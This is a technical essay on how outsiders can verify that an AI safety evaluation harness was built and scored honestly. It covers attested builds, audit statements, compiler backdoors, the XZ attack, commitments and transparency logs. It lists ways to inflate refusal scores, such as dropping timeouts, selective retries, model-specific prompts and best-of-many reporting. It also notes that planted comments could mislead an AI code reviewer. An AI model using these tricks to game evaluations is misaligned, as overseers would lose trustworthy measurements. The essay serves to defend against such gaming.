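*Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs builds in a confidential virtual machine. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) logs the files, while a Git monitor detects Git commands and records the repository address and commit. The system uses the hardware report to tie both logs to the finished program. Logging added about 5% to a single build of the Linux kernel, but 62% when 64 kernel builds ran at once, because IMA records the whole machine's activity. The Git monitor added almost nothing, but it could miss source code that a script downloads without a Git command, so the file log is still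 necessary.

Muto and Suzaki (2026), in *Attestable Build Chain*, use a similar log to strengthen reproducible builds. They argue that matching outputs can't show which compiler or other tools produced them, and that the 2025 design relies on the build system's own report of what it did. In their system, the verifier checks the virtual machine before the build and the log afterwards. Each new log entry changes a protected register:

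```
new value = H( old value | new entry )
```

Removing an entry later would cause a mismatch with the register's final value, which is included in a signed report. Muto and Suzaki tested the system on four open-source projects with 60 to 1,534 files. It detected both attacks they tried, an unexpected build tool and an altered list of components. The build itself still accounted for 80–97% of the running time.

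A verifier could use such a log to detect that the refusal-eval build had read a scorer file whose hash doesn't appear in commit C. But the verifier would also have much more to check. Someone has to supply the expected hash of every tool, and Muto and Suzaki acknowledge that the logs contain irrelevant entries.

| System | Hardware in the prototype | What the signed evidence covers | What protects the record from the build |
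|---|---|---|---|
| *Attestable builds* | AWS Nitro | Build image, source hash, output hash | A sandbox around the build |
| Galanou and colleagues | AMD SEV-SNP | Files used, repository, commit, output | Access rules in the Linux kernel |
| Arko and Asad | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX | Build image and full provenance record | Only the limits of the virtual machine; sandbox planned |
| Muto and Suzaki | AMD SEV-SNP | Files and tools used, component list, output | A register isolated from the operating system |

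### Proving a build without special hardware

Another approach does not require trusting a hardware vendor. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) run a compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that runs other programs and produces a short mathematical proof that it ran them correctly. Anyone can use the proof to check that a particular compiler turned a particular source file into a particular output, without repeating the compilation.

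Ron and Monperrus tested this on 200 randomly generated C programs and 52 source files from two cryptographic libraries, and all 252 compiled with valid proofs. However, the compiler was a teaching project of about 10,000 lines, far simpler than the ones that build PyTorch or the Linux kernel. Imamura considers such proofs impractical for complete software builds, because the resources needed to make them grow with the amount of computation. A smaller form of the regress also remains, since the verifier has to decide which compiler to accept. For an image like refusal-eval's, where most of the build is installing packages, attested builds are much closer to practical use.

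## What the auditor reviews, and code that cannot be published

Rebuilding, provenance and attested builds can all show that image D came from commit C, but not whether C runs a fair test, so somebody has to read the code. Outsiders then need evidence of what that person read and concluded. Reading the code has limits, because most of the code in an image comes from other projects and some attacks leave no trace in the source. Evaluators and developers may also refuse to publish some of their material.

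### A review tied to exact code

A letter approving "refusal-eval version 1.0" is weak evidence, because the developer can later give that version number to different code. The auditor should instead sign a statement that identifies the code by its hash. The in-toto format suits this as well as it suits provenance. SLSA's *Source*, the part of the specification that deals with repositories, lists code-review statements among its examples but doesn't define their fields. The auditor of refusal-eval might therefore design a format like this one:

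```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement v1>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "refusal-eval source",
      "digest": { "gitCommit": "<C>",
                  "sha256": "<hash of an archive of C>" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<the auditor's review format>",
  "predicate": {
    "lockfile": { "name": "requirements.txt", "sha256": "<hash>" },
    "scope": {
      "readInFull": ["harness/", "Dockerfile", "release.yml"],
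      "readInPart": ["inspect-ai"],
      "notRead": ["all other packages", "CUDA libraries"]
    },
    "findings": [
      { "issue": "timeouts left out of the total",
        "status": "fixed in C" }
    ],
    "conclusion": "approved for refusal tests"
  }
}
```

Git's commit hash usually depends on SHA-1, so the subject also has a SHA-256 digest, and the verifier should require that digest to match.

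The lockfile, here requirements.txt, pins the dependencies. It is part of commit C, so the commit's hash already covers it. Listing its hash separately makes it easy to see whether a later commit changed any dependency.

If the auditor's statement leaves out the scope of the review, readers might assume the auditor read everything in the image. The findings should include problems the developer chose not to fix, since these may affect how much readers trust the score. Any new commit, even one that corrects a typo, needs a new statement, though the auditor may only have to read the changes.

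### What a repository can prove about its history

A repository's hosting service, such as GitHub, can also sign statements about how a commit came to exist. SLSA's Source track grades these in four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it offers the auditor of refusal-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Source L1 | A version control system | An exact commit to review |
| Source L2 | A complete history, with a signed record of each new revision | Evidence of who changed the scorer and when |
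| Source L3 | Continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules | Evidence that, say, every change passed the tests |
| Source L4 | Agreement by two trusted people to every change on a protected branch | Evidence that no employee changed the scorer alone |

The hosting service has to create the L2 records at the time of each change, so the developer can't make them up afterward. SLSA also requires the organisation to stop anyone from moving or deleting tags, so there is no doubt about which commit v1.0 refers to. A rule counts only from the commit at which enforcement began. If the developer turns off two-person review for an afternoon to change the scorer, the rule counts only from the commit at which enforcement resumes.

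At L4, approval applies to the final version of a change, so an author can't add a line after the reviewer has agreed. It also applies to one repository and branch, and doesn't carry over when somebody copies the code elsewhere. But an organisation can give trusted bots a standing exemption, and SLSA's examples include Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates. New versions of other people's code could therefore enter refusal-eval without two people having read them.

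The greater weakness for a safety evaluation is that the organisation decides who counts as trusted. Two of the developer's employees could approve the lenient scorer, and the commit would still reach L4. An outside auditor without the organisation's authorisation may comment on a change but not approve it. The developer could fix this by requiring the auditor's approval for changes to the scorer. SLSA lets an organisation define such a rule and have the hosting service report it in the signed summary for each commit.

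### What to look for in a harness

Most code reviews look for bugs and security holes. A harness reviewer also has to look for ordinary-looking code that changes the score. Such code often has an innocent explanation. The examples below start from the invented results from earlier, with 700 plain refusals, 200 evasive answers and 100 compliant answers, for a refusal rate of 70%.

| What the code does | Innocent reason | Possible effect on the refusal rate |
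|---|---|---|
| Drops tasks that time out | Network faults aren't the model's fault | 76%, if 80 of the compliant answers are long and time out |
| Retries after an unsuitable answer | The judge sometimes returns nonsense | 79%, if 30% of the 300 other answers become refusals |
| Counts unreadable verdicts as refusals | The scorer needs some default | 74%, if 40 of the 300 other verdicts are unreadable |
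| Gives one model a different system prompt | Models expect different formats | 80%, if half of the evasive answers become refusals |

Dropped tasks are easier to spot if the harness must account for every request. Refusals, evasions, compliant answers and errors should add up to 1,000. The reviewer should also check what triggers retries and whether the log keeps the first answer. Retrying after a lost connection is harmless, but retries that depend on the content of the answer can skew the results.

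To find special treatment of particular models, the auditor can search for every place where the code reads the model's name. Some harnesses could recognise a model in other ways, such as by its vocabulary or the style of its answers, so it also helps to test the scorer on recorded answers whose correct scores the auditor knows. The auditor can run this test under several model names, and the results should be identical.

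A reviewer can learn little about selective reporting from the code, because each run may be honest. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading AI company tested 27 private variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best. A company could also run one model repeatedly and report the best result, though the effect would be smaller. If the refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 27 runs will on average be about two points too high. The reviewer can at least check that the harness reports every category of request. The evaluator can also fix the number of official runs in advance, issue one nonce for each, and ask about any nonce that doesn't come back in a signed report.

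Last, the auditor looks for any route by which data can leave the enclave, such as telemetry, crash reports, update checks and remote logins. The results file is a less obvious route. If the test requests are secret, a full log would reveal all 1,000 of them to the developer, so the harness should give the developer only totals. Even a single score with fifteen decimal places can hide about six characters of text, which is a good reason to round.

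### Dependencies that nobody reads

A harness usually contains much more third-party code than code written by its own developer. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) measured how much of such code had been reviewed by someone other than its author. The study covered the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, including PyPI, the Python package registry. Its tool traced each changed line to a commit and searched GitHub for signs of review. Only 9.0% of the packages had full review for all the updates studied, and about half of the updates had been only partly reviewed.

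Less popular packages may well do worse, and an approval on GitHub doesn't prove that anyone read the code carefully. The people who install packages rarely make up for this by reviewing the code themselves. *Trusting code in the wild* (2024) surveyed developers who use Rust. In 44 responses, developers described skimming an update for anything noteworthy, and in another 29 they gave the difficulty of reviewing every change as a reason they seldom or never do so.

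An auditor can't realistically read all of PyTorch and vLLM for one evaluation. Reading only the scoring packages is risky in Python, because any package can replace functions in any other package that runs in the same process. A logging library could swap the scorer for a lenient one while the harness runs. The developer can reduce this risk by running the scorer in a separate, isolated process with very few packages, which the auditor can then read in full. SLSA levels don't help much here, because an image's level is independent of the levels of its dependencies.

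### Thompson's compiler

Some attacks would survive even a complete reading of the source. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source code. Thompson built it in three steps:

1. Thompson changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept a secret password as well as the user's own.
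2. This change would be obvious to anyone who read the compiler's source. Thompson therefore added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself.
3. Thompson compiled this version once, installed it, and removed both changes from the source.

From then on, the clean source always produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program. The equivalent for refusal-eval would be a compiler that inserts code into the Python interpreter to detect the scorer and make it lenient. Rebuilds with that interpreter would still match, and the provenance record and any attested build would still link C with D.

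A rebuilder could switch to another compiler, but different compilers normally produce different machine code from the same source, so a mismatch would prove nothing. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, solved this problem by compiling twice, an idea that came from Henry Spencer. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler A is supposed to be the result of compiling source code S with A itself. The tester also needs a second compiler, T:

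```
X = S compiled with T
Y = S compiled with X
test: is Y identical to A?
```

X and A contain different machine code because different compilers made them. But if A has no backdoor, both are faithful translations of S, so they behave the same and compile S into the same output. Y must then be identical to A. If A has Thompson's backdoor, T doesn't put it into X, so Y doesn't contain it either and differs from A.

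The test works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. T can have bugs and even backdoors, as long as no backdoor affects this test. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers without knowing which second compiler the tester will choose. Wheeler demonstrated the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

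*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust* describes a later use of the test on GNU Mes, a small compiler from which developers can build a whole operating system. Its developers ran the test on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler considers this limited evidence because the three setups had so much in common. Somebody also still has to read the source, because the test shows only that it matches the program, and a compiler that passes can still be harmful.

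### The XZ Utils backdoor

The 2024 attack on XZ Utils let the attacker run commands on vulnerable servers without logging in (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024, *On the critical path to implant backdoors*). It did not require a corrupted compiler. The attacker split the backdoor into two parts. The malicious code was in the public repository, inside compressed files that looked like test data. According to *The xz attack shell script* (2024), the project's notes already described many of its test files as handmade, so reviewers had no source to compare them with. The second part was a changed build file that unpacked the hidden code. The engineer Andres Freund reported in the original disclosure, quoted in a message published by Openwall (2024), that this file was only in the release archive.

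Rebuilding from the archive would have revealed nothing. A mailing-list post hosted by LibrePlanet (2024) points out that Guix has a command for comparing a local build with the official one, but both builds would have started from the same archive and matched.

In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) built XZ Utils once from the archive and once from the repository. The results were identical at first, because the backdoor inserted itself only in builds that appeared to be for certain Linux distributions. When Malka imitated one of these, the library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210. Comparing the builds would therefore have exposed the attack, but only on a system the attacker had targeted. The comparison also depended on XZ Utils being reproducible.

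| Check | Thompson's compiler | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from the same inputs | Matches | Matches |
| Attested build | Accurately links clean source with a bad program | Accurately links the bad archive with a bad program |
| Reading the source | Finds nothing | Might find the changed build file, but only in the archive |
| What exposes it | Compiling twice with a second compiler | Building from the repository as well, on a targeted system |

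Auditors could compare the files in the archive with those in the repository, but honest archives often differ too, because they contain extra files that developers generate for convenience, such as manuals and setup scripts. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) favours making the archives reproducible, which would free auditors to concentrate on the repository. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) instead suggests a sandbox that gives each stage of a build access only to the files it needs. This would have stopped the XZ attack because the compiling stage could not have read the test files.

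The Dockerfile for refusal-eval takes the harness straight from commit C, so the developer can't hide a file in a release archive. The prebuilt Python packages could more easily contain hidden files. Imtiaz and Williams found that 20.1% of the updates they studied contained at least one file that was missing from the package's repository, though often for innocent reasons. The auditor can build the few most important packages from their repositories and compare the results with the published packages. The auditor should also question any binary file in the harness's own repository that nobody can regenerate from readable source.

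### What has to stay secret

Evaluators hide their test requests because models may learn the answers in training. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. Developers hide their inference code, the software that runs a model's weights to generate answers, because it can contain trade secrets.

Secret requests don't require a secret harness. The developer of refusal-eval can publish the scorer and Dockerfile and let the loader bring in the requests after launch. For whatever has to remain hidden, there are four main remedies:

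| Remedy | What the public can check | Whom the public must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private review with a published digest | The enclave ran the image that the auditor approved | The auditor | Legal agreements and the auditor's time |
| Salted hash commitment | Every run used the same hidden file, and later what was in it | The evaluator, until the file is public | Published requests are no longer secret |
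| Attested build of private source | The image came from source code with a particular hash | The hardware maker, the machine's host and the source's reviewer | Running the builder, and a separate review |
| Redacted code with an allow-list | The hidden parts call only permitted functions, if the redacted code is public | The checking tool, whoever wrote the list and the hardware maker | Rewriting code to use only permitted functions |

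### Private review with a published digest

In the most familiar arrangement, the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the source and publishes the image digest with the signed review. The auditor has to build the image personally, because a digest supplied by the developer may be D′, and the public could not tell. A second auditor, preferably chosen by someone other than the developer, would make a false approval harder to arrange.

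Publishing the hash of the source along with D is also worthwhile, even though outsiders can't use it immediately. If a court or regulator later demands the code, the developer can't hand over a more respectable version, because its hash wouldn't match. Most of the effort is human. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed their work more than computing did.

### Salted hash commitments

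An evaluator can publish a hash of a secret file before the test and release the file later. Anyone can then hash the file and confirm that the evaluator hasn't changed it. Cryptographers call this a commitment. A plain hash is unsafe for short texts, because anyone can hash guesses until one matches the published hash.

An outsider who knows roughly how the evaluator phrases the requests in refusal-eval may be able to recover one from its hash by hashing possible requests until one matches. With 20 possible openings, 500 actions, 10,000 objects and 50 endings, there are 5 billion possible requests. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes per second can try them all in five seconds.

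The evaluator can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random string, before hashing:

```
commitment = H( salt | request )
```

The outsider now also has to guess the salt. A random 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so testing even one request against all of them would take about 10²² years at the same speed. Unlike the salts that websites store next to password hashes, this one has to stay secret until the evaluator reveals the request. The salt should have a fixed length, so that nobody can later move the boundary between the salt and the request.

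Guessing also threatens hashes that people publish for other reasons. If refusal-eval's image contained one secret prompt and were otherwise public, an outsider could insert a guess, repeat the reproducible build and see whether the digest was D. A secret file of random bytes in the same layer as the prompt would prevent this. Imamura likewise assumes that hidden files are too unpredictable to guess. That assumption seems safe for a large program but less so for a build configuration with only a few likely settings.

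If the evaluator gives each request its own salt, the public can inspect a sample without seeing the rest. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 requests are so easy that every model refuses them. A random sample of 50 has about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. The sample has to be chosen at random after the evaluator publishes the commitments. Otherwise, the evaluator could prepare good requests for it. Each inspection uses up some of the test, because revealed requests may end up in training data.

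### Attested builds and automated audits

An attested build of private source still leaves the code unreviewed. Imamura proposes adding an attested audit, in which a second enclave runs automated checks on the same source. These might include scans for common security flaws, formal proofs, or code review by an AI model. The hardware then signs a report containing the source hash, the check settings and the results.

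A verifier compares the two reports. Both must contain the same source hash and the same build configuration, and the measurement of the finished program must match the one the running enclave presents. If the developer submitted clean code for the audit but built something else, the source hashes would differ. The auditing program has to be as open to inspection as the builder.

Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a security scanner for Python. Such a tool would probably pass the lenient scorer, because counting evasive answers as refusals isn't a security flaw. An AI reviewer could look specifically for lenient scoring, but the developer might plant comments in the code to mislead it. To limit selective disclosure, Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the results specify the required checks in advance.

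### Redacted code and syft-restrict

The fourth remedy lets each side read most of the other's code and strictly limits the rest. Trask and colleagues note that even secret inference code is mostly calls to public libraries such as PyTorch. Functions that add or multiply numbers contain no trade secrets and can't send anything over a network. A developer can therefore hide the order and arrangement of the calls, as long as something trustworthy confirms that every hidden call is harmless.

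They describe this process for PySyft, a library for running code on data that its owner doesn't want to share:

1. Each side uploads its code and private data to the enclave, and marks the parts of the code to hide.
2. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list.
3. Each side receives the other's redacted code, with a signed confirmation of that check.
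4. The enclave runs the code once both sides have approved it.

This protects well against leaks but not against cheating on the score. If the developer hides a line in the scorer that adds 0.2 to the refusal rate, the check still succeeds because addition is on the approved list. Hidden inference code could likewise use permitted arithmetic to recognise test requests and make the model more cautious. The scorer for refusal-eval should therefore contain no redactions. The visible code should also control what leaves the enclave, because hidden code could otherwise copy secret requests into its output.

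The approval step depends on people noticing what the code does, and older versions of PySyft provided little protection if they missed something. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) reports that versions up to 0.9.5 didn't check submitted code for dangerous operations and ran approved code without proper isolation. The Gemini pilot used the later 0.10 series. Rewriting existing software to fit an approved list can also take a lot of work, and in that pilot some of Google's code was neither inspected nor on the list.

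## Publishing and withdrawing approved images

Once the auditor has approved commit C of the hypothetical harness refusal-eval, outsiders need somewhere to look up the approved hashes and check whether the approval still stands. A public register can serve both purposes if each entry links one image to its source, measurements and review. A signed letter could list the same hashes, but someone who kept a copy wouldn't learn from it that the auditor had since found a flaw.

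### The register entry

The entry for refusal-eval might look like this (angle brackets replace long values):

```
name:         refusal-eval 1.0
source:       <repository>, commit C, SHA-256 <hash of an archive of C>
image:        D
measurements (M):
  AWS Nitro:           PCR0, PCR1, PCR2 <three hashes>; nitro-cli <version>
  Confidential Space:  image D; guest <versions>; <start command>; no overrides
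  Intel TDX, dstack:   <five register values>; guest <version>
test data:    <hash of the 1,000 requests>
build:        <build command>; BuildKit <digest>; copies of inputs at <address>
rebuilt by:   the auditor; <university group>
provenance:   <hash of build service B's signed record>
review:       <hash of the auditor's signed statement>
valid:        1 December 2026 to 1 March 2027
status:       approved
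```

One image needs several measurements because each platform adds its own system software. Google replaces the Confidential Space guest about once a month, so whoever keeps the register has to add new values even when D stays the same. According to *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), a blog post by the cloud provider kvant, most deployments spend more effort on managing reference values than on writing the policies that use them. The entry also includes tool versions so that outsiders can recalculate each measurement.

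The expiry date keeps an approval from standing indefinitely as its packages age if the auditor moves on to other work. Expiry stops new runs but doesn't cancel the scores from earlier ones. Any change to the status or the measurements should be a new signed and dated entry, so readers can see what the register contained on the day of a particular run.

### Exact digests or a trusted signer

A verifier can accept only the exact digests on a list, or accept any image that a named auditor has signed. Google's Confidential Space tutorial, in which one bank checks another bank's program, uses the second rule:

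1. Secundus Bank writes the program, builds the image and publishes it in its own registry.
2. Primus Bank audits the code and signs the image with its private key.
3. Primus puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the policy that protects its customer data.
4. At launch, Confidential Space looks for signatures on the image. Google's attestation service checks them and lists the valid ones in the token.
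5. The policy releases the data only if the token lists a signature from Primus's key.

When Secundus releases a new version, Primus audits and signs it without editing the policy. If the policy listed digests instead of a trusted signer, Primus would have to edit it for every release. Google argues that relying on signatures doesn't weaken security, because the same parties have to trust each other either way. That is reasonable for Primus, which both audits the images and owns the policy. In a safety evaluation, however, a regulator might control the policy while an outside auditor holds the signing key. If the policy trusts that key, the auditor, or anyone who stole it, could admit a new image without the regulator noticing.

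The tutorial also leaves gaps that would matter for refusal-eval. Primus reads the code but doesn't rebuild the image, so it signs whatever Secundus built. The signing command accepts a tag, which Secundus could point at a different image just before Primus signs. The auditor of refusal-eval should instead sign D, the digest of the auditor's own build. Confidential Space doesn't support keyless signing for this purpose, so the auditor has to protect a long-lived key.

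Signatures are hard to take back. Primus could delete its signature from its repository, but whoever launches the program chooses which repositories Confidential Space searches, so Secundus could save a copy of the signature and point Confidential Space to it. Primus would still have to change its policy, either by excluding that image or by replacing the key, which would mean signing every good image again.

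| | List of exact digests | Any image the auditor has signed |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The verifier has to update the list | Works as soon as the auditor signs |
| Stolen auditor's key | Admits nothing unless the verifier also takes its list from that key | Admits any image |
| Withdrawing one image | Remove its digest | Add a separate rule to exclude it |
| Suits | A few images that rarely change | Frequent releases |

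Confidential Containers also follows the signer rule, with the guest itself checking image signatures. In kvant's setup, the hardware report covers a hash of the signing policy, so a verifier can tell which signers the guest accepted.

An evaluation harness probably changes rarely enough for a digest list to be practical. The auditor can sign the list itself, so verifiers can fetch updates automatically and still see every image they accept.

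### SLSA's verification summary

Many readers of the register won't want to check the provenance record, the rebuilds and the review separately. They can rely on a verification summary, SLSA's compact signed statement that an image has passed someone else's checks. The auditor's summary for refusal-eval might be:

```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement v1>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "refusal-eval", "digest": { "sha256": "<D>" } }
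  ],
  "predicateType": "<SLSA verification summary v1>",
  "predicate": {
    "verifier": { "id": "<the auditor>" },
    "timeVerified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "resourceUri": "<address of refusal-eval 1.0>",
    "policy": { "uri": "<the approval rules>",
                "digest": { "sha256": "<hash>" } },
    "inputAttestations": [
      { "uri": "<B's provenance record>",
        "digest": { "sha256": "<hash>" } },
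      { "uri": "<the review statement>",
        "digest": { "sha256": "<hash>" } }
    ],
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": ["SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3", "HARNESS_REVIEWED"]
  }
}
```

The policy might require L3 provenance, two matching rebuilds and a full reading of the scorer. Including the policy's digest prevents the auditor from later substituting easier rules. "HARNESS_REVIEWED" is a custom value, which SLSA permits if it doesn't begin with "SLSA_".

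SLSA gives seven steps for checking a summary. The reader checks the signature, the image digest and the statement type. The reader then confirms that the signing key belongs to the named verifier, the resource address is the expected one, the result is "PASSED" and the required levels are present. The address matters because an auditor might approve an image only for practice runs, and without this check a developer could present that approval as one for official tests.

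A summary can also keep the details of a build confidential, which suits a harness whose source is private. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes Macaron, a working tool that issues these summaries. Its users can rely on someone else's checks or save the result of a slow check for later.

According to SLSA, the format offers no protection if the verifier is compromised. It also has no field for an expiry date or a withdrawal, and since version 1.1 even the time of verification is optional. An auditor could add an expiry date in a custom field, but under SLSA's rules software should ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so an ordinary tool would still accept the summary after that date. Issuing a second summary marked "FAILED" wouldn't help much either, because the developer could keep showing the first. The verifier therefore has to look up the expiry date and status in the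 register.

### How a transparency log works

Whoever keeps the register could also cheat, for example by adding D′ for one afternoon and deleting it afterwards. Publishing every entry in a transparency log makes such changes detectable. Most of these logs use a Merkle tree, the same kind of hash tree as in Tinfoil's tool for model weights. With four entries, combined in pairs, the calculation is:

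```
h1 = H(entry 1)     h2 = H(entry 2)     h3 = H(entry 3)     h4 = H(entry 4)
h12 = H( h1 | h2 )                      h34 = H( h3 | h4 )
root = H( h12 | h34 )
```

The log's operator signs the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so anyone who has saved an old root can detect the change.

**Inclusion proof.** Suppose refusal-eval is entry 3. To prove that it is in the log, the operator supplies h4 and h12. The verifier hashes the entry to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the signed root. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the log can hold, so 20 hashes are enough for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries. A log of Android apps that Google has archived contains 1,797,152 entries, so a proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes a public tool that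 looks up a phone's firmware or an app in such a log.

**Consistency proof.** This shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one, in the same order. If the log grows from four entries to six, then:

```
h56 = H( h5 | h6 )
new root = H( old root | h56 )
```

The operator supplies h56, and a verifier who saved the old root can calculate the new one. If the operator had deleted or altered any of the first four entries, the result wouldn't match. The proof usually takes a few more hashes when the old size isn't a power of two, but it stays short.

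**Witnesses.** These proofs can't stop an operator from keeping two logs. The operator could show the regulator a log without D′ and show a customer one that includes it, and both logs would pass every check. Witnesses are independent organisations that sign a root only after confirming that it is consistent with the last root they signed. If verifiers require signatures from four of five witnesses, two conflicting logs would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If verifiers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough.

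Some logs return a signed promise to add an entry before they add it. Apple's rules for logs of website certificates allow a delay of up to 24 hours. A verifier of refusal-eval should wait for the inclusion proof, since an operator might break the promise.

A log also can't show that an approved program is any good. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* notes that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the software, though it does keep an operator from secretly running a malicious build.

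### What Apple, Google and Tinfoil publish

Several companies already publish hashes of the software behind their AI services. They do it mainly to protect users' privacy or to prove which model is running, but an evaluation register needs similar mechanisms.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service for AI requests that are too large for a phone to process. Apple publishes the measurements of all the service's code in a transparency log. A phone encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a logged release can read it. Apple commits to publishing the software image of every production release within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. An evaluation could end before an image is published on that schedule, so a harness register should make each image available before its first official run.

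According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use Apple's tools to check the log's consistency, download the binaries and run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple has published source code only for selected components. Saagar Jha, quoted in Tsai (2024), points out that this code isn't open source and comes with a 90-day licence. Outsiders can therefore inspect the complete images but can't rebuild them.

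In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to make all binaries there public too, and adds an append-only record of the hardware. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies also built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the virtual machines.

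Google runs a similar service. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company publishes digests of its server programs in a ledger before those programs handle any traffic. The paper lists outside inspection of the attestation evidence as a plan for later releases.

Google hired NCC Group to review the system. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, and Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, summarise the results. Auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to trace a program to its source, so only Google and the auditors it admitted could do so. The tracing procedure, which Google was still developing, also had several gaps:

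- It didn't explain how to confirm that a signing key was genuine, so a signature from any key would have passed.
- Its worked example skipped the check that entries were in Sigstore's log. Auditors presumably had to do this by hand.
- Auditors couldn't easily tell whether some programs used settings that affected security but weren't in the log.

Any of these gaps would be serious in a register for refusal-eval. The first, for example, would let the developer approve D′ with its own key. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google as a whole. They considered this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data. That protection would be too weak for a safety evaluation of Google's own models.

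Tinfoil is most concerned with the model weights, and it lets outsiders recreate them. Anyone can run its open-source packaging tool on a public Hugging Face model at a fixed commit and compare the resulting root hash with the one in the hardware report. Tinfoil packaged a 554 GB model in under 14 minutes, so the check is feasible for anyone with enough storage. If the weights are private, users can confirm only that they are getting the same model each time.

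| Service | What the company publishes | Can outsiders inspect it? | Can outsiders rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Measurements of all code, every production image, some source | Yes, though sometimes up to 90 days late | No, because much of the source is private |
| Google's Private AI Compute, at launch | Digests of server programs | Only auditors whom Google admits | No |
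| Tinfoil's model packages | The packaging tool and the root hash | Yes, for public models | Yes, for public models |

### Flaws found after approval

Publishing approved images gives outsiders a chance to find flaws the auditor missed. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* reported a flaw in Private Cloud Compute that could have undermined its privacy guarantees. The researcher found it with Apple's own research tools and received $150,000. The flaw was in properly published software, so a phone's check of the log could not have caught it.

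The register therefore needs more than one way to mark an image that is no longer approved:

| Status | New runs | Earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Accept | Stand |
| Expired | Reject | Stand |
| Suspended | Reject until the auditor has investigated | Marked as under review |
| Withdrawn | Reject | Depends on the flaw, which the entry should describe |

Suspension is useful because a report of a flaw may be wrong, and checking it can take weeks. The public description can leave out the details of a security hole until the developer has fixed it.

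### Old images and stale registers

Suppose the auditor discovers that the scorer at commit C counts truncated answers as refusals. The developer fixes this in commit C₂, which produces image D₂. The auditor approves D₂ and withdraws D. If the developer's model does better with the old scorer, the developer has a reason to keep using D.

The hardware does not prevent this. The chip will sign M as before, and the auditor's old signature on D is still valid. The inclusion proof for the old approval still works, because the log never deletes anything. Security engineers call this a rollback attack. To prevent it, the verifier has to check the image's current status as well as its approval.

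The developer might also give the verifier a copy of the register from before the withdrawal. The keeper can guard against this by regularly signing a dated, serially numbered list of every image's current status and entering each list in the log. Verifiers then reject any list with a lower serial number than one they have already seen, and any list more than, say, seven days old, so a saved copy is useful for a week at most. A shorter limit would be safer, but a brief outage at the register could then hold up an evaluation.

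Software also needs a rule for handling an out-of-date list. According to *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* (Tong, 2026), Chrome and Firefox stop enforcing their certificate-log rules if their list of logs is more than 70 days old. That may make sense for a browser, which could otherwise block large numbers of legitimate websites. An evaluator should instead reject the run, because waiting a day for a fresh list does little harm and a developer could otherwise get D accepted by blocking updates.

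### What becomes of past scores

By the time the auditor withdraws an image, people will already have relied on scores from it. Which of those scores remain valid depends on what went wrong and often on when each run took place.

Apple faced a similar problem with a camera mode for photographs that have to serve as evidence. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the company as saying that each photo carries one timestamp from before the capture and one from after it. These prove that the photo was taken between those two times, so nobody has to rely on the phone's own clock. Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor.

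An evaluation can have the same two limits. The verifier records when it issued the nonce, and the hardware can't have signed a report containing that nonce before then. A transparency log records when the signed report arrived, so the hardware must have signed it by that time.

Suppose the verifier issued a nonce on 3 December and the test requests leaked on 10 December. If the signed report entered the log on 4 December, the leak can't have affected the score. Without the log entry, the developer could have trained the model on the leaked requests and run the test on 12 December with the same nonce. The nonce also sets the earliest time the hardware could have signed the report, which matters for flaws that have since been fixed. If the cloud provider repaired its chips on 1 December, a nonce from 3 December shows that the hardware signed the report after the repair.

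| What went wrong | What happens to earlier scores |
|---|---|
| The scorer counted 30 cut-off answers as refusals | Score the saved answers again; 70% becomes 67% |
| The test requests leaked | Scores stand if the signed report entered the log before the leak |
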